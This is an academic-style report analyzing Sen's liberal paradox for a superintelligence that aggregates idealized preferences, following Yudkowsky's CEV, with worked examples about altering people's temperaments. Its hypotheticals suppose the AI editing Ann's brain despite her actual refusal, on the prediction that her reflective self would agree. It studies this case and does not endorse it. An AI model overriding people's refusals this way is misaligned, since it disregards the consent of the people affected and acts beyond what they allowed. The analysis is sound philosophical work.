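# Sen's Liberal Paradox and an AI That Aggregates Idealized Preferences

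## Preferences, idealized preferences and personal spheres

The liberal paradox is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed that two plausible principles can conflict. The first is that a group should respect what all its members prefer, and the second is that each member should have the final say over some private matters. The same conflict arises for a proposal about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what humanity would want after learning more and thinking longer, wherever those wishes agree.

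Suppose such a superintelligence could safely change a person's brain to make her slower to anger. On reflection, everyone would favour some alteration of this kind, because a society of calmer people has fewer feuds. Yet each person is free to refuse it for herself, and Ann, who is fond of her temper, does. Little is lost if only Ann refuses, but if most people welcome calmer neighbours and refuse to change themselves, the calmer society that everyone would have favoured never comes about. Should the superintelligence follow the preference that everyone shares on reflection, or the refusals?

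### States, rankings and rules

In social choice theory, a *social state* is a complete description of an outcome, including what happens in each person's private life. The theory also covers coarser options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the alternatives may be candidates in an election, or whole states of a society with their distributions of income and labour. Only the finer descriptions include private matters. Suppose the society consists of Ann and her neighbour Ben, and the only open matter is who receives the alteration. There are then four social states: neither of them is calmer, only Ann is, only Ben is, or both are.

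A *preference ranking* orders the social states from better to worse for one person, possibly with ties. Ann might rank the state in which only Ben is calmer first, then the one in which both are calmer, then the one in which neither is, and last the one in which only she is. She must be able to compare any two states, and her comparisons must not run in a circle. The ranking does not show how much she prefers one state to another. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who introduced this framework in 1951, deliberately left out strength of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's.

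A *profile* is a list of rankings, one for each person, such as Ann's ranking together with Ben's. An *aggregation rule* turns a profile into a collective preference or choice. Pairwise majority voting, for example, compares states two at a time and favours whichever has more supporters. Arrow wanted a rule that people could settle on before anyone knew the preferences, so he required it to work for every logically possible profile, a condition called *unrestricted domain*. The designers of a superintelligence would be in a similar position, because nobody today can list what billions of people would want after ideal reflection.

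A person is *decisive* over two states if her preference between them determines the social choice, whatever the others want. In Sen's example, somebody who prefers pink walls to white should have them, even if a majority would like to see them white. A person's *personal sphere* is the set of choices over which she has the final say, each between states that differ only in her own affairs. Ann's sphere contains two choices. If Ben has not taken the alteration, she decides whether only she is calmer or neither of them is. If he has taken it, she decides whether both are calmer or only he is.

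An *opt-out right* is narrower than decisiveness. A person who is decisive over her temperament can insist on the alteration or reject it. An opt-out right only lets her refuse an intervention in her own sphere and keep the default. Ann can use it to keep the temper she has, but not to require the superintelligence to make her calmer if the others object.

The *weak Pareto principle* forbids the rule from choosing a state if everyone strictly prefers another available state. In the rankings above, Ann and Ben both prefer the state in which both are calmer to the state in which neither is. A rule that obeys the principle therefore cannot leave them both as they are when it could make both calmer.

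The Pareto principle, which says that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does, looks like one of the most harmless conditions in social choice theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a case in which one might drop it. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea, because it depends on their disagreement about who is likely to win. With better information, they would probably no longer both want to fight, which is one reason to care about what people would prefer if they knew more.

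### What a person would want

Yudkowsky explains the idea with two boxes, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked, and Fred will be disappointed. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along, as opposed to his decision to take box A.

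A person's *actual preference* is what she wants or chooses now. Her *idealized preference* is what she would want with better information, more reflection and better self-knowledge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives an example of each improvement. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade because you expect she would want it if she knew. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes might stop after seeing how much of the campaign came from bitterness toward the people who wear them.

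Temperament becomes relevant through self-knowledge. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, they would treat predictable regret after a modification much as they treat Fred's regret over the wrong box. On that view, a calmer Ann's approval is some evidence of what Ann already wants. It is weaker evidence than in the diamond example, because Ann has made no mistake about the contents of a box.

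Yudkowsky describes this kind of gap as the *distance* of a volition, meaning the difficulty of explaining it to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At medium distance, she would first need extended education and argument. At long distance, she would find her own volition incomprehensible. He also defines *spread*, the degree to which a person's idealized wishes are unpredictable, and *muddle*, the degree to which they contradict each other. For example, a person is muddled about bananas if she would not want a banana when she had one but would complain when she had none.

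### How CEV combines volitions

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, extends the treatment of Fred to humankind. The superintelligence would predict people's idealized wishes, accounting for how people would influence one another as they matured, and act where those wishes cohere. Arbital illustrates this with paperclip-making, the stock example of a disastrous goal for an AI. Nearly all idealized humans might want not to be turned into paperclips and still disagree about the best pizza topping. The superintelligence should then prevent humans from being turned into paperclips but not intervene in the choice of toppings.

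CEV therefore has the structure of a social choice procedure, as Baum (2020) observed in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Baum argued that CEV's designers must decide before the machine starts whose views count, how to identify those views and how to combine them. The machine could reconsider these decisions later, but how it did so would depend on the original set-up, much as male voters once decided whether women could vote.

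The method for combining preferences considers their strength and clarity as well as how many people hold them, so a minority can outweigh a majority. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might win against a minor and muddled preference of 60 percent. Coherence increases as more people agree and as they support their wishes with stronger emotion or more settled philosophy, and decreases as more people disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. Arbital applies this to animals: if most people would gain little from hurting them and a small group strongly opposes it, the small group should prevail.

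All of this requires information that Arrow's rankings leave out. Yudkowsky gives no formula for how strong one person's wish must be to outweigh the contrary wishes of six others. Unanimity avoids most of this difficulty because there is no opposition to weigh. But his rules still do not guarantee the weak Pareto principle, because a unanimous preference that was faint or hard to predict might not be coherent enough for the superintelligence to act on.

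Yudkowsky intends that caution, writing that "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." Preventing something takes less consensus than steering humanity toward one specific future, and an objection from a very distant idealized self deserves more attention than an instruction from that self. He imagines an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can grasp. This may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Altering everyone's temperament would actively steer humanity on a very large scale, so it would require the greater consensus.

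Yudkowsky presents CEV as an initial procedure, not a final order for society. Its purpose is to find out what people would want in its place, and it may rewrite or replace itself. Before the text was finished, he had also changed his mind about part of the procedure. He worried that if every large change required broad agreement, the programmers' first design would be too hard to revise, and people would have to compromise even on how to get rid of compromise. He therefore made the rules on coherence and influence optional, and allowed them in the starting procedure only if they did not obstruct its revision. So Ann cannot count on the asymmetry between blocking and creating, or on a bill of rights, which Yudkowsky left out of the starting design.

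### An aggregate and a refusal

Even if the optional rules apply, Ann's refusal differs from anything the superintelligence computes. The aggregate combines everyone's wishes as they would be under better conditions, while the refusal comes from one person as she is. Yudkowsky does give actual decisions, including momentary whims, some weight in a person's extrapolated volition, but a whim may be outweighed if her future self would predictably be horrified by it. Ann's refusal is then one consideration among several, so she does not have the final say.

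Making changes easy to block does not give Ann an opt-out right. Ten percent of humanity may be able to stop what 60 percent want, but Ann is one person among billions, and under a rule that weighs numbers and strength she would need allies. If she found enough of them, they might stop the alteration for everybody, including Ben, who may want it. With an opt-out right she needs no allies, and Ben remains free to accept. Similarly, the superintelligence leaves pizza toppings alone only because idealized people disagree about them. If idealized humanity ever came to agree strongly on a topping, the rules on coherence would not protect a person who wanted another.

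Yudkowsky gives refusal much more weight in dealings between humans. A friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. People predict each other badly, he says, and they have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. He does not extend this rule to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that warned Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway would not be helping Fred. But Fred is asking for something dangerous, while Ann is asking to be left as she is, and a reason to deny Fred's wish does not by itself justify imposing a change that Ann refuses. Yudkowsky also denies that a CEV has any moral authority over people who disagree with it, so Ann would be free to keep her opinion, but the CEV might still change her temper.

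*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a rule closer to a personal sphere. A modified CEV would count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for her well-being or if she would approve of counting it. This rule screens preferences before the superintelligence combines them, whereas an opt-out right leaves the preferences as they are and limits what the superintelligence may do to her afterwards. The screening would not help Ann much if the others want her calmer for her own good.

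## Sen's theorem and its proof

Ann prefers a society in which both she and Ben are calmer to one in which neither is, but she refuses to be made calmer herself. A better aggregation rule would not always resolve this kind of conflict, because Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give two people the final say over even one matter each. Since no such rule exists, a superintelligence could not find one with more computing power.

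### The three conditions

Sen requires the rule only to choose at least one state from any finite set of social states, not to rank them all from best to worst. He shows that no such rule can meet three conditions together.

Two of Sen's three conditions are unrestricted domain and the weak Pareto principle. The third, *minimal liberalism*, requires that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of different states. The Pareto principle and people's decisiveness apply to choices from sets of states of any size. For example, if Ann is decisive over states x and y and prefers x, the rule must not choose y from any set that also contains x.

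Minimal liberalism demands much less than what most people mean by liberty. One of Sen's examples of a private matter is whether a person sleeps on her back or her belly. The condition requires only that she have a say over this when the rest of the world is fixed in one particular way, so she might lose it if something unrelated changed, such as her neighbour buying a dog. Only two people need such a say, and everyone else may have no rights at all. The condition requires two people because a single right-holder causes no conflict. A rule that always followed Ann's ranking would respect both her private choices and every unanimous preference.

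In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), the economist Kotaro Suzumura points out another gap in the condition, whose formal statement does not require the two states to differ only in a private matter. The theorem therefore applies just as well to two ministers who each have the final say over one public decision.

### Prude and Lewd

Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two men, Prude and Lewd. There are three social states: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or no one does. Prude most wants no one to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it, because he fears how Lewd might behave afterwards. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, because he thinks Prude needs the education.

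| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |

What a person reads seems to be his own affair, so Prude and Lewd are each decisive over whether he himself reads the book or no one does.

The rule cannot choose that Prude reads the book, because Prude prefers that no one does and has the final say between those two states. It cannot choose that no one reads it, because Lewd prefers to read it himself and has the final say between those two. It cannot choose that Lewd reads it, because both men would rather Prude did. The rule therefore has no state left to choose, and society's preferences would form a cycle, since it would have to prefer no one reading to Prude reading, Prude reading to Lewd reading, and Lewd reading to no one reading.

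This conflict arises only for some profiles. If Lewd most wanted to read the book himself, the two men would disagree about which of them should read it. The rule could then give it to Lewd without violating anyone's right or any unanimous preference. Unrestricted domain prevents the rule's designer from assuming such convenient preferences. Sen's response to conflicts like the original one was to let individual rights override unanimity.

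### Rights over separate pairs

The two men's rights overlap, since both concern the state in which no one reads the book. The contradiction does not require this overlap, because Sen's proof also covers the other possibilities. If two people are decisive over the same pair of states, their rights contradict each other whenever they disagree about that pair. If their pairs have no state in common, the proof needs four states, w, x, y and z.

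One person ranks these w, x, y, z, from best to worse, and is decisive over x and y. The other ranks them y, z, w, x and is decisive over z and w. For each state, another is available that the conditions put above it:

| State | Better state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x | w | Both people prefer w |
| y | x | The person decisive over x and y prefers x |
| z | y | Both people prefer y |
| w | z | The person decisive over z and w prefers z |

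The rule again has no option left to choose. In a larger society, the others could hold either of these two rankings, and both unanimous preferences would remain. Suzumura, who takes the example from Julian Blau, calls the two people meddlers because each cares more about the other's pair than about their own.

Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, obtain the same cycle from the same two rankings without giving anybody a personal sphere. In their model, certain pairs of states have a default order, which society may reverse only with everyone's consent. Suppose that the defaults place x and z each above both y and w. Both people rank w above x and y above z, which reverses those defaults. But one person ranks x above y and the other ranks z above w, so those two defaults stand. Society must then prefer w to x, x to y, y to z and z to w. For these rankings, giving everyone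 a veto therefore works no better than giving them personal spheres, although Curello and Sinander also find some default orders that avoid this problem.

These proofs use each right in only one direction. Suzumura notes that the Chatterley example still works if Prude has only the right to refuse to read the book and Lewd has only the right to insist on reading it. Opt-out rights also work in one direction, so the theorem can apply to them.

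Suppose Ben's ranking mirrors Ann's. His first choice is for only Ann to be calmer, followed by both of them, neither of them, and only himself. Ann is allowed to refuse the alteration if Ben has accepted it, and Ben is allowed to refuse it if Ann has not.

Ann's right rules out the state in which both are calmer, because she would rather keep her temper and have only Ben calmer. Ben's right rules out the state in which only he is calmer, because he would rather keep his temper too. The weak Pareto principle rules out the state in which neither is calmer, because Ann and Ben both prefer the state in which both are. The only remaining state is the one in which only Ann is calmer, and her right rules that out too if she may also refuse the alteration when Ben has not taken it. Limiting people's rights to a right to refuse alterations therefore does not avoid Sen's conflict.

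Ann and Ben are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did. In 1975, Fine identified the Chatterley example as a prisoner's dilemma too.

### What the proof does not need

A social preference is *transitive* if, whenever society finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, it also finds x at least as good as z. Arrow required this, but Sen requires only that strict social preferences never form a cycle, so that every finite set contains a best state. For example, society might prefer x to y and y to z but be indifferent between x and z. Its preference would not be transitive, but x would still be a best state among the three.

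Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, a rule must make one person a dictator if it produces a transitive ranking for every profile and satisfies both the weak Pareto principle and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Independence means that the social ranking of two states depends only on how people rank those two. Sen's theorem assumes neither transitivity nor independence. It still holds if the rule only has to find a best state, a weaker requirement that makes Arrow's conditions compatible. But Sen's conditions are stronger than the absence of a dictator, because at least two people must each have the final say over some pair of states.

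Sen's theorem has no independence condition, but Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, argue that minimal liberalism discards similar information because it works on one pair of states at a time. When Lewd has the final say over two states, the rule ignores how Prude ranks them. If Prude reversed his preference between Lewd reading and no one reading and kept his other preferences, he would prefer no one reading to Prude reading, Prude reading to Lewd reading, and Lewd reading to no one reading. His preferences would form a cycle, but Sen's conditions would use the same information as before.

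The same is true of Lewd. If he reversed his preference between the two states over which Prude is decisive, his preferences would run in the same circle as Prude's. So a rule that meets Sen's conditions must give the same result for the real Prude and Lewd as for two people who both have circular preferences, and it is unsurprising that this result is circular. Saari had earlier proved that one can construct every example of Sen's theorem this way.

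Saari and Petron propose to restore some of the lost information by counting how many other states a person ranks between the two being compared. A decisive person would keep her right to decide the pair only if nobody else ranked it in the opposite order with at least one state in between. They prove that under this restriction, rights and unanimous preferences never produce a cycle. They also prove that in any cycle of Sen's kind, every member of society has at least one objection this strong that somebody else's right overrides. They read the example as less about individual liberty than about a society whose members all hurt one another.

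The restriction has drawbacks, however. Prude and Lewd each rank a third state between the two that the other has the right to choose between, so both men lose their rights, and the rule may then make Prude read the book. Whether an objection counts as strong also depends on which states are available. Suppose that Ben ranks white walls in Ann's bedroom immediately above pink ones. His objection to pink does not count as strong, so Ann may have pink walls. If half-pink walls then become available and Ben ranks them between the other two, his objection becomes strong enough to stop her, although he dislikes pink no more than before.

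Another way to avoid the contradiction is to drop the assumption that society's choices reflect a single preference. Sen considered a rule that follows the three conditions when only two states are available, and has Prude read the book when all three are. Under this rule, society would choose no one reading over Prude reading, as Prude's right requires, but would have Prude read the book once Lewd reading it became a third option. The contradiction returns if the conditions also apply to choices among three or more states, as they do in the statement above.

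### When rights contradict each other

Under minimal liberalism, a right-holder may be decisive over only one pair of states. But if Ann may choose the colour of her walls when Ben's are white, she would normally expect to choose it when his are yellow too. Suzumura, writing with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik, finds it hard to see why anyone who accepts the narrower right should object to the wider one. In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that these wider rights can contradict each other even without the Pareto principle.

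Suppose that Ann and Ben each have a bedroom with white or yellow walls, and that each has the final say over their own walls, whatever the colour of the other's. Ann wants her walls to match Ben's, and Ben wants his to differ from hers. (Suzumura and his co-authors tell the story with shirts.) If both rooms are white, Ben prefers yellow for his own, so his right rules that state out. If Ann's is white and Ben's is yellow, Ann prefers yellow for hers. If both are yellow, Ben prefers white for his, and if Ann's is yellow and Ben's is white, Ann prefers white for hers. Ann's right therefore rules out two of the four states, and Ben's rules out the other two.

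The economist Michael Farrell called the structure behind such contradictions a *critical loop*. A critical loop is a sequence of pairs of states in which each pair starts where the previous one ended, and the sequence returns to its first state without repeating any other. Every pair lies in somebody's personal sphere, but no single person's sphere contains them all. In the bedroom example, the loop runs from both rooms white, to only Ben's yellow, to both yellow, to only Ann's yellow, and back to both white. Ben controls the first and third changes, and Ann controls the second and fourth.

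An assignment of rights is *coherent* if it contains no critical loop. Suzumura proves that an assignment is coherent exactly when, for every profile, some ranking of all the states agrees with each person's preferences over her own sphere. If there is a critical loop, each right-holder could prefer the earlier state to the later one in each of her pairs. The preferences that the rights protect would then form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. This can happen even if each person's own preferences contain no cycle, because nobody holds all the pairs.

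Conversely, if there is no critical loop, any circle of protected preferences would have to lie within one person's sphere, which is impossible because her own ranking contains no circles. Suzumura shows that protected preferences without circles always fit into a complete ranking. So, as Farrell and Gibbard found, coherent rights are compatible with unrestricted domain, while incoherent rights conflict with it even if the rule ignores unanimity.

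Coherent rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle. Prude's and Lewd's rights are coherent, as are the rights in the four-state proof, but in both cases adding the unanimous preferences creates a cycle in the social preference.

For temperament, the difference between a full personal sphere and an opt-out right matters. If Ann and Ben can each insist on the alteration or reject it, whatever the other has done, their spheres contain a critical loop that runs from neither being calmer, to only Ann, to both, to only Ben, and back to neither. If Ann wanted to be calmer exactly when Ben was, and Ben wanted to be calmer exactly when Ann was not, their rights would contradict each other just as in the bedroom example.

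Opt-out rights alone cannot produce a cycle, because each refusal leads to a state in which one fewer person has taken the alteration. This holds for any number of people, provided each may only refuse a single intervention and keep a fixed default. A superintelligence could therefore honour everyone's refusals together if it did not also have to follow unanimous preferences.

Gibbard considered another way to make wide rights consistent. A person would keep a say over all her private choices, but her preference for one option would be protected only if she held it whatever everyone else did. Ann's wish to match Ben's walls would not be protected, since the colour she wants depends on his. Suzumura proves that these protected preferences never form a cycle.

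Rights limited to unconditional preferences can still conflict with the weak Pareto principle. In Gibbard's example, one person wants white walls for himself and the other wants yellow, whatever color the other person has. But each cares more about the other's walls than about his own, and wants them to be the color he prefers for himself. Ann and Ben's case has the same pattern. Each wants to keep their temper as it is whatever the other does, but both prefer the state in which both are calmer to the one in which neither is. If the rule protects their unconditional preferences, neither becomes calmer, and the weak Pareto principle forbids that result. To avoid the conflict, Gibbard proposed that a person should sometimes waive a right when using it would leave him no better off.

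## What changes when the preferences are idealized

The only information about people's preferences that Sen's proof uses is how each person ranks the states, so it applies both to what people want now and to what they would want after learning more and thinking longer. But a superintelligence that follows idealized preferences and also lets people refuse has two rankings for each person, and the outcome depends on which ranking it uses for which purpose.

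There are three cases to separate. In the *actual case*, which is Sen's own, the rule applies both unanimity and rights to actual preferences. In the *idealized case*, it applies both to idealized preferences, so a person counts as refusing only if she would refuse on reflection. In the *mixed case*, it applies unanimity to idealized preferences, but actual people exercise the rights. A superintelligence that acts on everyone's reflective wishes and still lets Ann say no belongs to the mixed case. This division and the calculations about Ann and Ben are original to this report.

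A fourth combination would apply unanimity to people's actual preferences and rights to their idealized ones. Ann's idealized preferences could then block a change that everyone, including Ann, now wants, which is not the purpose of an opt-out right.

### Ann and Ben in numbers

A person's temper is *edited* if the superintelligence makes that person calmer, and *kept* if it does not. By default, both tempers are kept, and each person may refuse the edit. Suppose Ann and Ben each gain 1 from keeping their own temper and 3 from having the other's edited.

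| State | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both edited | 3 | 3 |
| Neither edited | 1 | 1 |
| Only Ben edited | 4 | 0 |
| Only Ann edited | 0 | 4 |

These payoffs give the same rankings that earlier made opt-out rights conflict with unanimity. Ann and Ben both prefer "both edited" to "neither", by 3 to 1. Ben's right to opt out puts "neither" above "only Ben edited", since he prefers it by 1 to 0, and Ann's puts "only Ben edited" above "both edited", since she prefers it by 4 to 3. Society's preferences therefore form a cycle.

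The conflict occurs whenever each person gains from keeping their own temper but gains more from the other's edit. If the larger gain were 1.1 instead of 3, the rankings and the circle would stay the same, but honouring both refusals would leave each person only 0.1 worse off, compared with 2 in the original example. Sen's theorem therefore shows that the two principles conflict, but not how much people lose as a result.

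The conflict also survives in a large society, where nobody cares much about any one neighbour's temper. Suppose each of 1,001 people gains 1 from keeping her own temper and 0.003 from every other person's edit. If everyone is edited, each person gets 3. The first person to refuse gets 4, and each of the others loses only 0.003. Everyone else also gains 1 by refusing, but if everyone refuses, each person gets only 1. Ann now cares far more about her own temper than about any one neighbour's, but her thousand small preferences about other people add up to more than her preference about herself.

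Yudkowsky's proposal takes account of how strongly people want things. Payoffs that reflect this strength settle the conflict that rankings cannot, but only by violating one of the two principles. In the two-person case, each refusal raises the refuser's payoff by 1 and lowers the other person's by 3, so a superintelligence that added up the payoffs would edit both people and override both refusals.

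A rule that honours such refusals has to disregard the 3s. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) studies people whose payoffs, like Ann's and Ben's, are the sum of a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part. Mori's condition of *individual sovereignty* is stronger than an opt-out right. When two options differ only in what happens to one person, society must follow that person's preference, even if the options are gambles. Mori proves that if society also ranks gambles by their expected value, its payoff must be a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts alone. What people want for others can influence only the weights.

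For Ann and Ben, this leaves only the 1s. Society must then choose "neither" whatever positive weights it uses, although both people would prefer "both edited". Mori accepts such results and gives up the weak Pareto principle. Mori also reports a nearly opposite result from the same year, by Eden and Piacquadio. In their result, if social welfare rises whenever any person's total payoff rises, it depends almost entirely on the other-regarding parts. Information about how strong preferences are helps a superintelligence apply either principle, but it does not reconcile them.

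### When both principles use idealized preferences

Reflection might not change Ann's or Ben's payoffs. Ann can know all the facts about her temper, understand why she likes it, and still prefer to keep it while Ben loses his. Their idealized preferences then produce the same cycle as their actual ones.

Idealization could still weaken the condition of unrestricted domain, since a rule for idealized preferences only has to work for the profiles that reflection can produce. If no one who reflected enough could rank the states as Ann and Ben do, the designers could ignore such rankings. The definition of an idealized preference does not establish whether reflection would remove them. If even one such profile remains, no rule can always respect both principles.

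Now suppose that reflection changes one thing. Ann and Ben each come to see their own temper as a burden, and would gain 1 from losing it instead of 1 from keeping it. They still gain 3 from the other's edit. Their idealized payoffs are then:

| State | Idealized Ann's payoff | Idealized Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both edited | 4 | 4 |
| Neither edited | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ben edited | 3 | 1 |
| Only Ann edited | 1 | 3 |

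"Both edited" is now everyone's first choice, and neither idealized person would refuse. The conflict has disappeared, even though each person still cares more about the other's temper than their own.

This solution may not satisfy the actual Ann. If she says no, the superintelligence edits her anyway because it predicts that she would say yes after reflection. Her right protects her only against changes that her idealized self would reject. She would also have to trust the superintelligence's prediction of that self, since she cannot check it.

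### When the actual Ann refuses

In the mixed case, Ann's actual refusal counts again, which produces a simpler contradiction than Sen's. The states "both edited" and "only Ben edited" differ only in Ann's temper. Idealized Ann prefers "both edited" by 4 to 3, and idealized Ben prefers it by 4 to 1, so the weak Pareto principle rules out "only Ben edited". The actual Ann prefers "only Ben edited" by 4 to 3 and refuses the edit, so her right rules out "both edited". If these are the only two states available, the rule cannot choose either.

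Sen needed at least two people with rights to produce a conflict, but here one person with one right over one pair of states is enough. The two principles order that pair in opposite ways, so the conflict doesn't involve a cycle of three or more comparisons. When only one person has rights in Sen's setting, a rule can avoid conflict by following her ranking. This doesn't work in the mixed case because Ann has two rankings.

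The contradiction also doesn't require a meddlesome preference. Ben gains a great deal from Ann's edit, but idealized opinion would still be unanimous if he gained only 0.01. Under a common stronger version of the Pareto principle, which applies when somebody prefers a change and nobody opposes it, he could even be indifferent. If Ann were the only person in the world, her idealized preference alone would be unanimous, and her refusal would still contradict it.

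This one-person version is an old problem about paternalism. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences in machine learning, describes a smart pantry whose owner takes Doritos whenever they are available. The pantry could infer that the owner prefers Doritos, but the owner might rather eat something healthier and give in only because the Doritos are there. A pantry that followed idealized preferences would withhold them. The chapter recommends that a system which overrides people for their own good should let them insist on their original choice, which amounts to an opt-out right for the actual person.

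A person and her idealized self can agree about what is good for her but differ in how much risk they will accept. In Mori's example, a car passenger and society both want the passenger to avoid serious injury, but society is more cautious about the risk and requires a seatbelt. Ann might likewise agree with her idealized self about the value of friendship and the harm a temper can do, but refuse because she is less willing to risk a change to her brain.

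The table compares the three cases under the two assumptions about reflection. In both columns, the actual Ann and Ben want to keep their own tempers.

| Case | Reflection changes nothing | On reflection, each wants to be edited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Circle of three states | Circle of three states |
| Idealized | Circle of three states | No conflict |
| Mixed | Circle of three states | Contradiction over one pair |

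Reflection that leads people to accept an edit removes the conflict in the idealized case but creates a new one in the mixed case, because the more it leads them to accept edits, the more often their idealized selves will disagree with their present selves. Reflection would help in both cases if it instead made Ann and Ben stop caring about each other's temper but left them fond of their own. Nobody's idealized self would then favour the edits, and the refusals would stand.

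The contradiction also disappears if we assume that idealized Ann would want the superintelligence to respect her present refusal, even if it is mistaken. She would then not prefer an edit against her will, so idealized opinion would not be unanimous. Some people would probably want their refusals respected, even mistaken ones. But better information and more reflection do not guarantee that everyone would, and a person who expects to be grateful for the edit afterwards has a reason not to want this.

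### Why acting only on coherent wishes does not help

CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, so it leaves alone the private choices about which they disagree. This restriction does not prevent Sen's conflict, which arises where people agree.

Ann's and Ben's four states form six pairs. With the original payoffs, they agree only that "both edited" is better than "neither". They disagree about the other five pairs, which include every choice that one of them has a right to make. A superintelligence that acted only on coherent wishes would therefore find no agreement to override any single refusal, but acting on their one agreed preference would mean editing both people despite both refusals. Restricting CEV to coherent wishes doesn't remove the conflict with their rights, because the unanimous preference causes it.

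In the mixed case, idealized people can be unanimous about the pair that Ann's right covers. Greater coherence then gives the superintelligence a stronger reason to override her. Counting her actual refusal as disagreement would barely help, since she is one person among billions. If the rule gave her refusal enough weight to stop the edit every time, Ann would have her opt-out right, and the superintelligence would no longer be following unanimous idealized preferences about her temper.

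Yudkowsky includes another safeguard for a young AI. If people's volitions prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. This safeguard deals with wishes that are unpredictable or contradict themselves. Ann's and Ben's idealized wishes may be predictable and consistent, in which case it would not apply. The designers could extend it to every clash between a unanimous idealized preference and an actual refusal, but a pause leaves Ann's temper as it is, so her refusal prevails for as long as the pause lasts.

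### How researchers have applied the theorem to AI

Research on AI has mostly dealt with actual preferences rather than idealized ones. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), an early paper on impossibility results, drew on population ethics instead of Sen. Eckersley considered theorems in which several plausible principles together require a cycle of outcomes, each better than the last. He proposed letting an AI treat some comparisons as uncertain, and proved that making only one comparison uncertain is never enough, because the others still imply an answer to it.

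The same reasoning applies to Ann and Ben. Suppose the superintelligence becomes uncertain only about whether "both edited" is better than "neither". Given the refusals, it still ranks "neither" above "only Ben edited" and "only Ben edited" above "both edited". If its preferences are transitive, it must therefore rank "neither" above "both edited". To remain uncertain, it would have to doubt at least one of the refusals as well. Eckersley admits that it is hard to know how a machine should act on such uncertainty, and lists options that include doing nothing, choosing at random and asking for human supervision. In the mixed case, asking for supervision means asking actual people, including Ann, who has already given her answer.

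Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Mishra gave each person a "protected domain", a set of pairs of outputs over which that person's preference should prevail. Mishra concluded from the theorem that no democratic version of the method can align a model with everyone, and recommended building models for particular groups of users or particular tasks.

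In Mishra's example, a model might say that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, or that the matter is complicated. Person A ranks these statements "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". Person B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets B decide between "not fascist" and "complicated", and holds that "complicated" should beat "fascist". But these rankings do not produce Sen's conflict. The rule can choose "not fascist", since that respects B's right and there is no statement that both people prefer to it. A conflict would arise if B ranked the statements "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated", and A could decide between "fascist" and "complicated".

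The theorem does not depend on this example, but Mishra's conclusion is also stronger than the theorem. Sen showed that every rule fails for some profile of preferences, not that a model trained on feedback must violate somebody's private preferences whatever people want. It is also doubtful that a model's public statement about a party belongs to anyone's personal sphere. Another of Mishra's examples, a user's wish not to encounter racist language from a classroom assistant, is closer to a private matter, at least if the developers can adjust the assistant for that user alone.

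Stanford's chapter presents Sen's theorem with the original story of Prude and Lewd. It applies the theorem to AI through *nosy preferences*, its term for preferences about what happens to other people, such as not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb. The chapter argues that these preferences are ubiquitous in alignment and content moderation, so Sen's conflict is likely to matter in practice. It discusses the smart pantry and the right to override separately, without connecting either to Sen's theorem, so it does not cover the mixed case.

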